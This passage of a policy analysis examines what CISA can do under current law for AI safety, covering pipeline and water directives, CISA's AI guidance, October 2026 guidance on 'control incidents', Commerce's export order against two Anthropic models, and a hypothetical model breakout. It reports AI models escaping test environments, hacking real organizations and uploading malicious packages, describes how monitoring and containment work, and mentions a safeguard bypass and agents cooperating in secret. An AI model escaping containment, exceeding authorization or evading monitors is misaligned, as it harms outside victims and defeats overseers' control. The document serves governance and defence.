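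TSA issued its first compulsory directive to major pipeline companies within three weeks. The companies had to report cyber incidents to CISA, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their practices with the guidelines they had been free to ignore. A second directive, in July, required specific protective measures. CISA could not issue such orders itself, but it advised TSA on the threats and technical countermeasures, and TSA's authority made that advice binding.

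TSA could move this fast because Congress had given it explicit power after the September 11 attacks to issue urgent security directives without first asking for public comment. It can also fine companies that disobey.

TSA had acted quickly, and pipeline companies complained that some of its detailed requirements did not suit their equipment. In July 2022 TSA rewrote the second directive to specify results, such as preventing an intruder in the office network from reaching the pipeline's controls. Each company could propose its own way to achieve them, subject to TSA's approval. CFATS had given chemical plants similar freedom.

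The directives are also still temporary, so TSA has to keep renewing them, though it proposed permanent rules in November 2024. There is little public evidence on how much harder pipelines have become to attack, and in 2023 the DHS inspector general called for better tracking of whether companies had complied. The episode does show that an agency with clear legal authority can turn advice into a duty within weeks.

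#### Water systems

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tried something similar for drinking water in 2023, on a much weaker legal footing. States regularly inspect public water systems in "sanitary surveys". In a memorandum of March 3, EPA told the states that existing regulations required them to cover the cybersecurity of the equipment that runs these systems in their surveys.

Arkansas, Iowa and Missouri challenged the memorandum in a federal appeals court the next month. According to JD Supra, they argued that it was a new rule, issued without the public notice the law requires. Two water industry associations filed their own challenges. The court suspended the memorandum on July 12, and EPA withdrew it on October 11. In *Withdrawal of Cybersecurity Memorandum of March 3, 2023* (Fox, 2023), the head of EPA's water office encouraged the states to review cybersecurity voluntarily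 and promised technical help. The court never ruled on whether EPA had read its regulations correctly.

The challengers had practical objections as well. Iowa's attorney general said the requirement would have raised water prices in small towns and rural areas (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Bird Glad Biden Administration Withdraws Water Rule*, 2023). The American Water Works Association, which had challenged EPA in court, repeated its call for strong cybersecurity measures after winning, but objected to sanitary surveys as the wrong tool (AWWA, 2023).

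About six weeks after the withdrawal, hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard took over a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. They had been looking for a brand of device that came with a simple default password. The memorandum might not have prevented this, because states typically survey a water system only every three to five years. But changing a default password costs little and is some of the oldest security advice, and many water utilities had not done it.

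EPA's failure suggests that CISA would struggle to stretch its existing authority. EPA already regulates drinking water and had a rule to reinterpret, whereas CISA has no comparable rule for software companies or AI developers. Section 5 of the 2018 Act also bars CISA from reading new regulatory power into the Act's general language.

### Who decides whether the forum stays open?

Voluntary cooperation also depends on the government continuing to take part. DHS created the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), whose confidential meetings ended in March 2025, under a provision of the Homeland Security Act that lets the Secretary establish advisory committees. No statute required CIPAC to exist, so DHS could abolish it without asking Congress.

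The decision "frustrated and alarmed" infrastructure operators, Smart Cities Dive reported. In Federal News Network's *CISA at a crossroads amid workforce cuts, paused partnerships* (June 2025), a technology industry official argued that CISA's staff cuts had made partnership more important because the agency would need to draw on companies' resources. CIPAC's replacement, ANCHOR-CI, did not arrive until July 1, 2026, so companies lacked CIPAC's protection for almost 16 months. Chinese hackers were seeking lasting access to American infrastructure during that time, FDD (2026) noted in a policy brief.

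DHS had reasons to replace CIPAC. Nick Andersen told Cybersecurity Dive that its charter had never explicitly focused on cybersecurity and that some operators had no clear place in it. CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* reports that ANCHOR-CI lets CISA quickly convene a group on an emerging threat and lets CISA's director add individual companies to existing sectors. These reasons don't explain why DHS closed CIPAC before its replacement was ready.

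The next Secretary could close ANCHOR-CI as abruptly as DHS closed CIPAC. Under the Homeland Security Act, such committees also end after two years unless the Secretary extends them. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress could itself establish a legal framework for these partnerships, including protection for confidential discussions.

A new charter may not be enough to make companies speak frankly. ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* reports that three election technology companies told the news site Votebeat they had begun to share less of their sensitive information with CISA. Some feared that details of their vulnerabilities could leak, or that officials could use those details against them in a more politicized environment.

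### When is advice enough?

Advice works best when the company that pays for a precaution also gets most of the benefit. Edwards found that organizations fixed listed flaws about 2.5 times faster when ransomware gangs were known to use them. No law required most of them to hurry, but they could easily picture what would happen if they delayed.

Voluntary advice also works better when CISA needs to persuade only a few companies. A manufacturer that abolishes default passwords protects every utility that later buys its controllers. Persuading thousands of small utilities to change the passwords themselves is much harder, even if they all agree they should. This is a good argument for the approach behind Secure by Design, regardless of how the pledge turned out.

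Companies are least likely to follow advice when a precaution is expensive and other people would suffer most of the harm from skipping it. Colonial had its own reasons to avoid a shutdown, but other people also suffered when gas stations ran out of fuel. The conflict is sharper for an AI developer deciding whether to delay a profitable model because it might help criminals. In such cases CISA can supply the technical argument, but someone with the power to impose a rule or withhold a contract usually has to act on it.

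## What has CISA offered on AI?

CISA has made technical arguments about AI mainly through guidance that companies are free to ignore. Most of this guidance treats AI as software that attackers might break into or use as a weapon. In October 2026, after AI models had broken into real organizations during testing, CISA helped write advice for incidents caused by a model's own actions.

### AI as software to be secured

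In August 2023, Christine Lai and Jonathan Spring of CISA published a blog post called *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*. They argued that AI is a kind of software, so its makers should build security into it from the start, as CISA's Secure by Design campaign was asking other software makers to do.

CISA published its AI roadmap in November 2023, two weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development and use of AI. The roadmap was a plan for CISA's own work and imposed no requirements on anyone else. It set CISA five tasks: to use AI responsibly, help others secure their AI systems, protect infrastructure from malicious uses of AI, work with other agencies and governments, and hire and train people who understood AI. Staff losses in 2025 set back the hiring and training.

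Later that month CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published guidelines for secure AI development, which agencies from 18 countries endorsed. Developers including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI contributed. The voluntary guidelines mainly advised companies that provide AI systems to consider threats while designing a system, protect the model and its data from theft or tampering, test its security before release and monitor its behavior afterward. These measures were meant to keep attackers from stealing or subverting an AI system, and the guidelines did not address dangers that a model might pose even if it were perfectly secure.

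Executive Order 14110 also required the agencies that lead the critical infrastructure sectors to assess the risks of AI in each one. To help them, CISA issued a template in December 2023 and sorted the risks into three categories, which GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes:

- attacks using AI, such as automated messages that trick employees into revealing sensitive information;
- attacks on AI systems that support infrastructure, such as manipulating one into harmful actions;
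- failures in the design or implementation of AI that lead to malfunctions or unintended behavior.

By 2023, CISA had recognized that AI could do harm without an attacker. Suppose a water utility uses AI to control chlorine levels, and the system misreads a sensor and adds too much. The water becomes unsafe even though nobody has hacked the system. CISA attributed such failures to poor planning or engineering, much as people do when other equipment fails.

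DHS used the same three categories in its April 2024 guidelines for infrastructure owners and operators, which were also voluntary. It advised them to find out where they used AI, including in products they had bought, measure the risks, and make someone responsible for managing those risks.

### The 17 risk assessments

Only federal agencies had to complete the sector assessments. Nine agencies had 90 days to do so, and by January 2024 they had submitted 17, one for each sector and one for a subsector. GAO compared the assessments with six activities it considered the foundation of a useful risk assessment. It counted an activity as fully addressed only if the assessment covered every element of it.

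| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
| --- | --- |
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partially |
| Identify how the sector uses or might use AI | All fully |
| Identify the potential risks, including their likelihood and impact | 16 partially, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 fully |
| Match those measures to particular risks | None fully |

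The main gap was that only one assessment identified how likely the risks were. Without that information, an agency could list both a convincing phishing email and a rare failure of an AI-controlled valve but could not judge which deserved more attention. The agencies had not worked out which risks were most serious, so they also could not match their remedies to those risks.

CISA was partly responsible. GAO found that DHS's initial guidance did not fully cover all six activities, and the template CISA revised in August 2024 still did not fully address likelihood. CISA planned another update that November. DHS accepted GAO's recommendation to close the remaining gaps quickly.

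GAO checked whether the assessments were complete, not whether they were accurate. In early 2024 agencies had little experience from which to estimate how often AI would fail in a dam or a hospital, so some of the missing numbers would have been guesses. The agencies had little opportunity to improve their assessments, because President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, days before the second round was due, ending its requirement for annual assessments.

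### Sharing information about AI threats

CISA published its AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook on January 14, 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's program for working on threats with companies and foreign partners, developed it after two exercises in responding to AI security incidents. The playbook encouraged AI developers and organizations that use AI to voluntarily tell CISA about attacks and vulnerabilities. It included checklists of helpful details to report and explained how CISA would protect and share the information it received.

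The Trump administration wanted a more permanent channel, and its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center (AI-ISAC). Several infrastructure sectors already have such centers, where companies exchange warnings about attacks. The AI-ISAC would be the first for a technology rather than a sector, according to Cybersecurity Dive. That could suit AI better than sector-based centers, because a flaw in a widely used model might affect banks, hospitals and power companies at once.

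Nick Andersen, then head of CISA's cybersecurity division, told reporters that several agencies were reviewing a draft memo on how to set up the center. Officials had no timeline and were still considering different designs. He wanted to get the relationship right so that companies would not feel they needed to build "a separate, parallel group." He said this before CISA launched ANCHOR-CI in July 2026, and it is unclear whether the center has since advanced beyond the draft. Gold Eagle, the Treasury-led clearinghouse for software flaws, may have taken over part of the center's purpose.

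### Advice for organizations that use AI

The May 2025 guidance on data security continued the earlier approach. NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center released it, with CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom as co-authors. It covers the data that organizations use to train and run AI systems. HSToday's *NSA’s AISC Releases Joint Guidance on the Risks and Best Practices* describes this data as a vital part of the AI supply chain.

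An attacker who can alter a model's training data may be able to change what the model does without modifying the model directly. In voluntary guidance, the agencies recommended keeping records of where data came from and using digital signatures to detect changes. They also warned about data drift, in which the world changes until a model's training data no longer resembles the inputs it receives.

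In December 2025, CISA and its Australian counterpart, with several other agencies, published voluntary principles for using AI in operational technology. The agencies advised operators to keep people involved in important decisions and make sure equipment would fail safely if the AI went wrong.

AI agents can take actions as well as give answers, so an agent's error at a power company could affect operations before anyone had read its output. On May 1, CISA (2026), the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*. The guide pairs the security risks with recommended precautions for organizations that want to adopt agents. HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI* notes that infrastructure and defense organizations were increasingly using agents in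 systems their missions depended on.

CISA has done less, at least publicly, to help operators defend themselves with AI. Executive Order 14409 directed it to help rural hospitals, local utilities and others obtain suitable tools, but there is little public evidence yet that the tools have reached them. Many of these organizations would also need someone to run the tools and fix the problems they find.

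CISA's newest advice is about defending against other people's AI. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reported on December 3 that the agency had described intrusions by AI agents across government and critical infrastructure. CISA urged organizations to tighten access controls and arrange authorization in advance. Arranging authorization presumably means deciding beforehand who may disconnect a system, so that staff do not have to seek approval while an agent is moving through their network.

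### The October 2026 guidance

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies disclosed that models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organizations and websites. Anthropic said in a September assessment of four such incidents that its models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

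Nobody knows how common these escapes were. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that many of the companies' own researchers thought hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes might have occurred over the summer. If so, the companies failed to notice most of them.

On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which contains ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI systems "do not act as intended or authorized." "Super intelligence," or SI, is the administration's preferred term for AI in general. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, took part through CAISSI, its center for testing AI models, and NSA through what it now calls its Super Intelligence Security Center (NSA, 2026). Although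 CISA helped write the guidance, Geller found the agency still missing from the White House AI task force in early November.

The practices are mainly for organizations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, which in practice means frontier developers and the firms that test models for them. Companies that deploy agents may also find the practices useful. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, notes a special concern with unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. Developers sometimes weaken a model's safeguards on purpose to find out what it could do without them, which makes a mistake in the test environment more dangerous than the same mistake with the finished product.

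#### What counts as an incident?

NIST, NSA and CISA define an "SI control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. Those limits can be explicit or implicit and include measures that let people oversee the agent. An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. An event can qualify even if it affects no one outside the company.

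A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident but did not. An example might be an agent finding an unsecured way out of its test environment and not using it.

A footnote compares control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, with the government's usual definition of cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or its information is the target. The same event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without instructions. But a control incident can happen without a break-in, as when an agent makes an unauthorized payment, contacts outsiders without permission or moves physical equipment it was supposed to leave alone.

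Under this definition, an agent that copies its own weights to an outside server without instructions has plainly caused a control incident. The same act may or may not be "without lawful authority," the test in CISA's proposed reporting rule under CIRCIA. The guidance does not change the law, so the developer's legal duty to report remains uncertain.

#### What the agencies recommend

The ten practices follow the stages that security teams already use for ordinary cyber incidents:

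| Stage | Practices |
| --- | --- |
| Prepare | Technical controls; staff and organizational readiness |
| Detect | Monitoring for unexpected activity; checking and securing the monitors |
| Respond | Keeping and analyzing evidence; shutting down undesired activity |
| Recover | Verifying and strengthening containment before an agent resumes work |
| Report | Coordinating with affected parties; notifying the government; informing the public |

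Most of the technical advice is conventional. Developers should give agents no more access than a task requires, monitor them and be able to stop them quickly. Less conventionally, NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to expect that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities." Security teams usually plan for an intruder who may or may not come, but here the potential intruder is an agent the company has already put inside its own systems.

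The agencies also want people, as well as AI systems, to test the safeguards. They advise using AI for these tests only where it could not harm critical systems by acting outside its assigned scope. Johnson describes this as a caution against relying solely on AI to monitor and restrain other AI. The advice also addresses a more immediate danger, that an AI system told to attack the safeguards might exceed its instructions.

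Relying on AI for monitoring is nonetheless common. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, told Congress in October that developers relied almost entirely on other AI systems to watch models under test. He said they did so because there was too much data for people to read.

#### Auditors, shutdowns and executives

The governance advice is more relevant to AI safety advocates than the technical details, because it concerns who can stop a project and who checks the company's work.

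NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers work with independent external auditors and evaluators. A company's own staff may be reluctant to report that an expensive test was unsafe, or may have stopped noticing a weakness they see every day. Johnson reported that critics say Anthropic and OpenAI depend too heavily for this work on a few little-known nonprofits and research organizations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why they do not use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms have more experience investigating break-ins, but they may know less about why a model behaves as it does. A thorough audit probably needs both kinds of knowledge.

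Developers should also have policies on when to take a model or a test offline. Without one, an engineer who sees something strange must decide on the spot whether it justifies interrupting work that may have cost a great deal. A policy written in advance makes that decision easier, and harder for a manager to overrule under pressure. The agencies want developers to set criteria for how serious an incident is and to run drills, so that staff have practiced a shutdown before they need to carry one out. They leave severity scores partly to future work.

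According to Johnson, the agencies also want senior executives to learn about the relevant risks and then be more personally involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. This makes it harder for a company to treat a serious incident as a technical problem that a distant team has fixed. But an executive who understands the risks may still restart the project because a competitor is ahead, and the guidance gives no outsider the power to object.

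#### Victims and the government

An organization attacked by a runaway agent may not know where the attack came from. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that developers set up a way for outsiders to report incidents to them, and their eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties. Both are voluntary for the developer and give the victim no right to be told. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism seems fair about legal rights, though a voluntary document could not have created any.

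The ninth practice, notifying the government, would give officials information they cannot get under CIRCIA, which puts the duty to report on the victim. The October guidance encourages the developer to report too. But CIRCIA's legal protections for voluntary reports concern cyber incidents, so they may not cover a control incident that involves no compromised computer, such as an unauthorized payment. A cautious lawyer could advise a developer not to report such an incident.

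#### Have developers responded?

No leading developer appears to have said publicly whether it will follow the ten practices. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since a company can adopt advice without announcing it.

At least one developer was already moving in a similar direction. On September 28, nearly three weeks before the guidance appeared, OpenAI set out early guidelines of its own in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It wrote that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for success at tasks. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star." The guidelines also covered how to investigate incidents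 in which a model misbehaves.

This overlap will make the effect of the October guidance hard to measure. If OpenAI improves its shutdown procedures next year, the reason could be the government's advice, the company's own guidelines or the embarrassment of the summer.

### How far does the shift go?

The idea that AI can cause an incident by itself predates the summer's escapes. CISA had a category for unintended behavior in 2023, and NIST held a workshop on AI incidents on May 14, 2026, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) describes the resulting report, which covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. CISA took a new step in October when it joined in advising developers to prepare for agents that get around their controls, even when nobody has attacked the agent and the developer has not told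 it to.

The new category is narrow. It excludes an attack on a hospital by an agent that a criminal directs, because the agent is following instructions. It also excludes the actions of an agent that an attacker has taken over through hidden commands, which NIST, NSA and CISA treat as instructed. A chatbot that gives a user lethal advice would probably fall outside the category too, unless the answer breached a control on the model's task.

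The guidance is also about managing incidents, a familiar task for a cyber defense agency. A developer could follow all ten practices while training a model that many AI safety advocates believe nobody should build. The practices might help the developer notice and contain the model's misbehavior, but they include no test of whether it is safe enough to release.

NIST may do more than CISA to spread the idea. It plans to update its general guidelines for responding to cyber incidents and to clarify how developers, deployers and users should divide responsibility. If those guidelines cover control incidents, security teams at banks and utilities could start planning routinely for misconduct by their organizations' own AI agents.

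## Which aims of AI safety advocates can CISA advance under present law?

CISA can do the most to protect AI models from theft and make infrastructure harder to attack, since these aims overlap with its ordinary work. It can also gather some information about incidents and help test models. It has no power to make a developer delay or withdraw a dangerous model, and it has very little to do with biological weapons.

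The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger controls on advanced AI, lists seven tasks from the 2018 Act in its profile *Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)*. Only one, securing federal systems, comes with a power to give orders. The profile is somewhat out of date, since it leaves out CIRCIA and still names a chief AI officer who left in 2025.

### Theft and attack

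Under section 2202(c)(5), a developer can ask CISA for help protecting its model weights. CISA could probably offer at most a confidential test of the developer's defenses and warnings about how foreign hackers operate. In the October 2026 guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA also advise developers to find and restrict any channel through which an agent already inside their systems could copy model weights or run a model unmonitored. They recommend limiting agents, where possible, to network addresses on an approved list.

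A developer can decline all of this. No federal agency has a clear general power to make AI companies protect their model weights. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI, a leading developer, asks governments to require developers, the services that run models, and users to secure the systems they control.

Some members of Congress would look to the NSA rather than CISA for expertise. MeriTalk reported that a bipartisan Senate bill would have the NSA write a security playbook for advanced AI, and that the House version also covers personnel vetting. Vetting would help against dishonest employees, whom scanning a company's network does little to reveal.

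Hardening infrastructure fits CISA's powers more closely. The agency's free scans, catalog of exploited flaws and duties under Executive Order 14409 all serve this aim. A hospital that fixes its network is safer from both criminals who use AI and runaway AI agents, so advocates can support the work without agreeing on which danger is greater. CISA lacks enough staff to reach thousands of small operators and the power to make any of them act. Some sector regulators have that power, as TSA does for pipelines.

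### Reports, tests and standards

Advocates want developers to report serious incidents, including those in which their models harm someone else, but CIRCIA puts the duty to report on the victim. A bill on AI "kill switches" would make developers report incidents and preserve the forensic records that investigators need, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). California already requires large frontier developers to report some critical safety incidents to a state office, but its definition centers on deaths, injuries and signs of catastrophic risk, so a break-in that only exposed data might not count.

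Independent testing has support in both parties. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the administration to mandate safety standards and independent tests (Johnson 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). CISA can advance this aim through Executive Order 14409, which gives it a share of the work on a classified test of models' hacking abilities. CISA could presumably help make the test realistic, since its staff know what equipment utilities run. But it cannot demand a model from a developer, and outsiders learn nothing from a classified result.

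Even unclassified testing has become less open. The Office of Senator Budd (2026) released a letter about reports that officials had told CAISSI, then called CAISI, to stop publishing its test results for frontier models.

President Biden used a stronger power in Executive Order 14110, which Trump later revoked. The order told the Commerce Department to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to make developers of the largest models report their safety test results. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a new California law that requires a state agency, by January 2028, to designate independent organizations to assess new frontier models. Another California law sets up a registry of AI auditors a year later.

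CISA can recommend standards to developers, but it can impose them only on civilian agencies that use AI. A directive could, for example, limit which systems an agency's AI agents may reach. Congress or the states would have to set any binding rules for developers.

### Loss of control and biological misuse

CISA's work on loss of control consists of advice. Johnson reported that the October guidance tells developers to look for places where agents could leave notes for each other and cooperate in secret. This is useful for containing an agent. CISA can also help organizations that an escaped agent attacks, but it has no authority over how a developer trains a model or what goals the model acquires.

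CISA can do almost nothing about biological threats at present. Even if Congress lets it take over BioWatch, that program could only detect pathogens after their release. The Departments of Health and Human Services and Agriculture regulate laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens, but neither has clear authority to make an AI developer stop its model from giving dangerous biological advice.

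The table sets out these limits. Its third column is mostly inference, because few sources discuss what CISA could do for advocates specifically.

| Aim | CISA's legal hook | The most it could deliver | What is missing | Who holds the missing power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protect model weights | Technical help "upon request" | A test of a developer's defenses; warnings about hackers | A duty to meet a security standard | Commerce, for transfers abroad; otherwise no one clearly |
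| Harden infrastructure | Technical help; Executive Order 14409 | Scans, tools and warnings | Power to make an operator fix a flaw | Some sector regulators |
| Incident reporting | CIRCIA, once the rule takes effect | Reports from victims | Reports from the developer whose model caused the harm | California, in part; Congress could require more |
| Independent testing | Executive Order 14409 | More realistic tests of hacking ability | A right to test models and publish the results | The President, in part; California, from 2028 |
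| Enforceable standards | Power to recommend measures; directives to agencies | Advice to developers; rules for agencies' own use of AI | Power to write rules for developers | Congress and the states |
| Delay or withdraw a model | None | An order to civilian agencies to stop using it | Power over the developer | Commerce, through export controls |
| Prevent loss of control | General cybersecurity duties | Advice on containing agents; help for victims | Authority over training | No one clearly |
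| Prevent biological misuse | Almost none | Detection of a release, if CISA receives BioWatch | Authority over models and laboratories | Health and Agriculture, for laboratories only |

### How Commerce made Anthropic withdraw two models

On June 12, 2026, Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to get a license before letting any foreign national use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, two models it had just released. The requirement applied worldwide and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

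Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) traces the export control order, through press reports, to a warning from an American company. Researchers had reportedly found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's models that let users find unknown software flaws and write working attack code. In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models shared them.

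On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic described them as American organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. CISA exists to help such organizations, and the order had taken a useful defensive tool away from them for two weeks. Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases," according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). DW reported that Commerce withdrew the controls on June 30, after Anthropic made commitments that included actively looking for security risks and addressing them. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1.

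CISA has no comparable power. It could have warned Anthropic about the bypass and offered to help, but Anthropic would have been free to keep both models online. CISA also probably had no formal say in the decision. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, according to S&P Global (2026).

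#### What export controls were designed for

Commerce acted through an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a license for a particular activity. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to specific Chinese buyers who might be connected to weapons of mass destruction. The letter to Anthropic instead applied to every foreign national in the world.

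Commerce cited two legal grounds. One is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown found several weak points in this case:

- Commerce had never treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. An earlier rule, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only the weights.
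- Foreign customers used the models over the internet and never received a copy. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote access of this kind was not an export.
- A bill pending in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought the department lacked it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls less than three weeks after imposing them, so the letter's legal basis remains doubtful.

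Even on firm legal ground, export controls would be a poor tool for AI safety. They regulate who receives a technology and set no rules for how a developer tests or contains a model. They affected American users in June only because Anthropic could not separate those users from foreigners. A developer that checked its customers' nationality in advance could comply with the same order and keep serving an American criminal. The controls also do little about a model that misbehaves inside the developer's own laboratory. Once someone has published a model's weights, the developer can no longer limit who has them. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

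Commerce might have a stronger legal case for restricting a model that could help design a biological weapon, because it has long used these letters against weapons of mass destruction. The restriction would still apply only to foreigners.

The episode showed that the government could get a frontier model withdrawn within a day, but not through the kind of process many advocates had asked for. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases but called this system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc." Five Democratic senators complained of 18 days of closed negotiations and warned that unpredictable interventions could push customers toward Chinese models, according to CyberScoop's *Dem senators criticize Trump administration decisionmaking on AI security risks* (2026).

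Since then the administration has relied more on requests. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 because the government asked it to. In July, a CNBC story reposted by ChinaTechNews, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), reported that officials were choosing which companies could use new models, though a White House official denied that the administration approved releases. The administration reportedly finished its framework for covered frontier models in August without publishing it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only." In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. CISA helps design the framework, but Executive Order 14409 gives it no power to delay a release.

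### A model breaks out of a test

Suppose a developer is testing how well an unreleased model can hack. A configuration error connects the test to the internet, and the model breaks into a company that sells appointment software to hospitals and a federal health agency. Several other agencies use an earlier model from the same developer.

In a similar case, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. The company said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement but did not know who was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that people familiar with the investigation had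 told Reuters that OpenAI did not notice the attack until after the FBI was notified.

#### The victim

When a software company discovers a break-in and does not know who is behind it, CISA can offer to help remove the intruder and restore the company's systems. It can also ask for logs and copies of any malicious code. The company may refuse, or call only the FBI. If the CIRCIA rule were in force and covered the company, the company would have 72 hours to report the break-in, and CISA could eventually subpoena the information.

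CISA might also be able to help victims of cyberattacks with AI tools. The five senators wrote that Hugging Face had to rely on a Chinese model during its breach because safeguards on American frontier models got in the way. CISA has access to Mythos Preview and could perhaps use it to analyze an attack, but no public document says whether CISA may do this for a private victim.

If the agent got in through an unknown flaw in a common product, CISA can work with the product's maker on a fix and publish a warning. Once a fix exists, CISA can add the flaw to its catalog, since a break-in by an agent would presumably count as exploitation. Civilian agencies would then have to patch it, within three days in the most serious cases. Hospitals that use the product would get the warning but no deadline. The warning would probably not name the victim, because the law protects what the company shared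 and because naming it would make other companies less willing to call.

#### The developer

Tracing the attack is the FBI's job. Suppose it identifies the developer on Thursday.

CISA can now ask the developer what the agent did, whether it broke in anywhere else, and whether it still holds stolen passwords. The 2018 Act lets the Secretary "request additional information" from companies on areas of responsibility the Secretary assigns, a power broad enough to cover these questions. CISA can also recommend the October practices, such as keeping evidence and checking the containment before any agent resumes work.

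CISA cannot demand any of this. The developer may keep its logs to itself, continue testing the next morning and release the model a month later. Other victims might not learn that the agent had also entered their systems. Under CIRCIA, the developer would at most have to report damage to its own systems, such as the parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure that its models compromised.

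#### Federal agencies

CISA has more power over federal agencies. Its *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* require the health agency to notify and consult CISA if the break-in affected the agency's information, even though a contractor ran the system.

The other agencies have no incident to report, because the earlier model has done nothing wrong on their networks. But if CISA concluded that the model posed a substantial threat to them, CISA could issue an emergency directive ordering them, for example, to list every place where they use the model, restrict its permissions or disconnect it. The usual exemption for military and intelligence systems would apply.

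The law for federal agencies also defines incidents more broadly than CIRCIA does. Its definition covers violations of security or acceptable-use policies, so if an agency's own AI agent violated such a policy, the agency would probably have to tell CISA even if nobody had hacked anything.

#### Which agency comes next?

CISA has no authority to compel the developer. The FBI can investigate, but a prosecution would be difficult. Under Executive Order 14409, the Attorney General must prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, and *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) lists the main federal hacking law among the laws the order names. Most offenses under that law require intent, and this developer, OpenAI, did not mean to attack anyone. Hugging Face's chief executive said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent.

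CAISI could test the model if the developer agreed. Commerce could restrict foreign access to it, although rules about foreign military intelligence don't fit an accident during a test well. State officials might ask more questions than federal officials, as 15 state attorneys general did after the Hugging Face breach.

Federal plans for cyber incidents have no obvious place for such a developer. CISA's *NCIRP Update Public Comment Draft* (2025) divides the response into four lines of effort: helping to protect systems, pursuing the attacker, providing intelligence, and the victim's response. The developer is neither the attacker nor the main victim, yet it holds the best evidence of what happened.

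### What advocates gain indirectly

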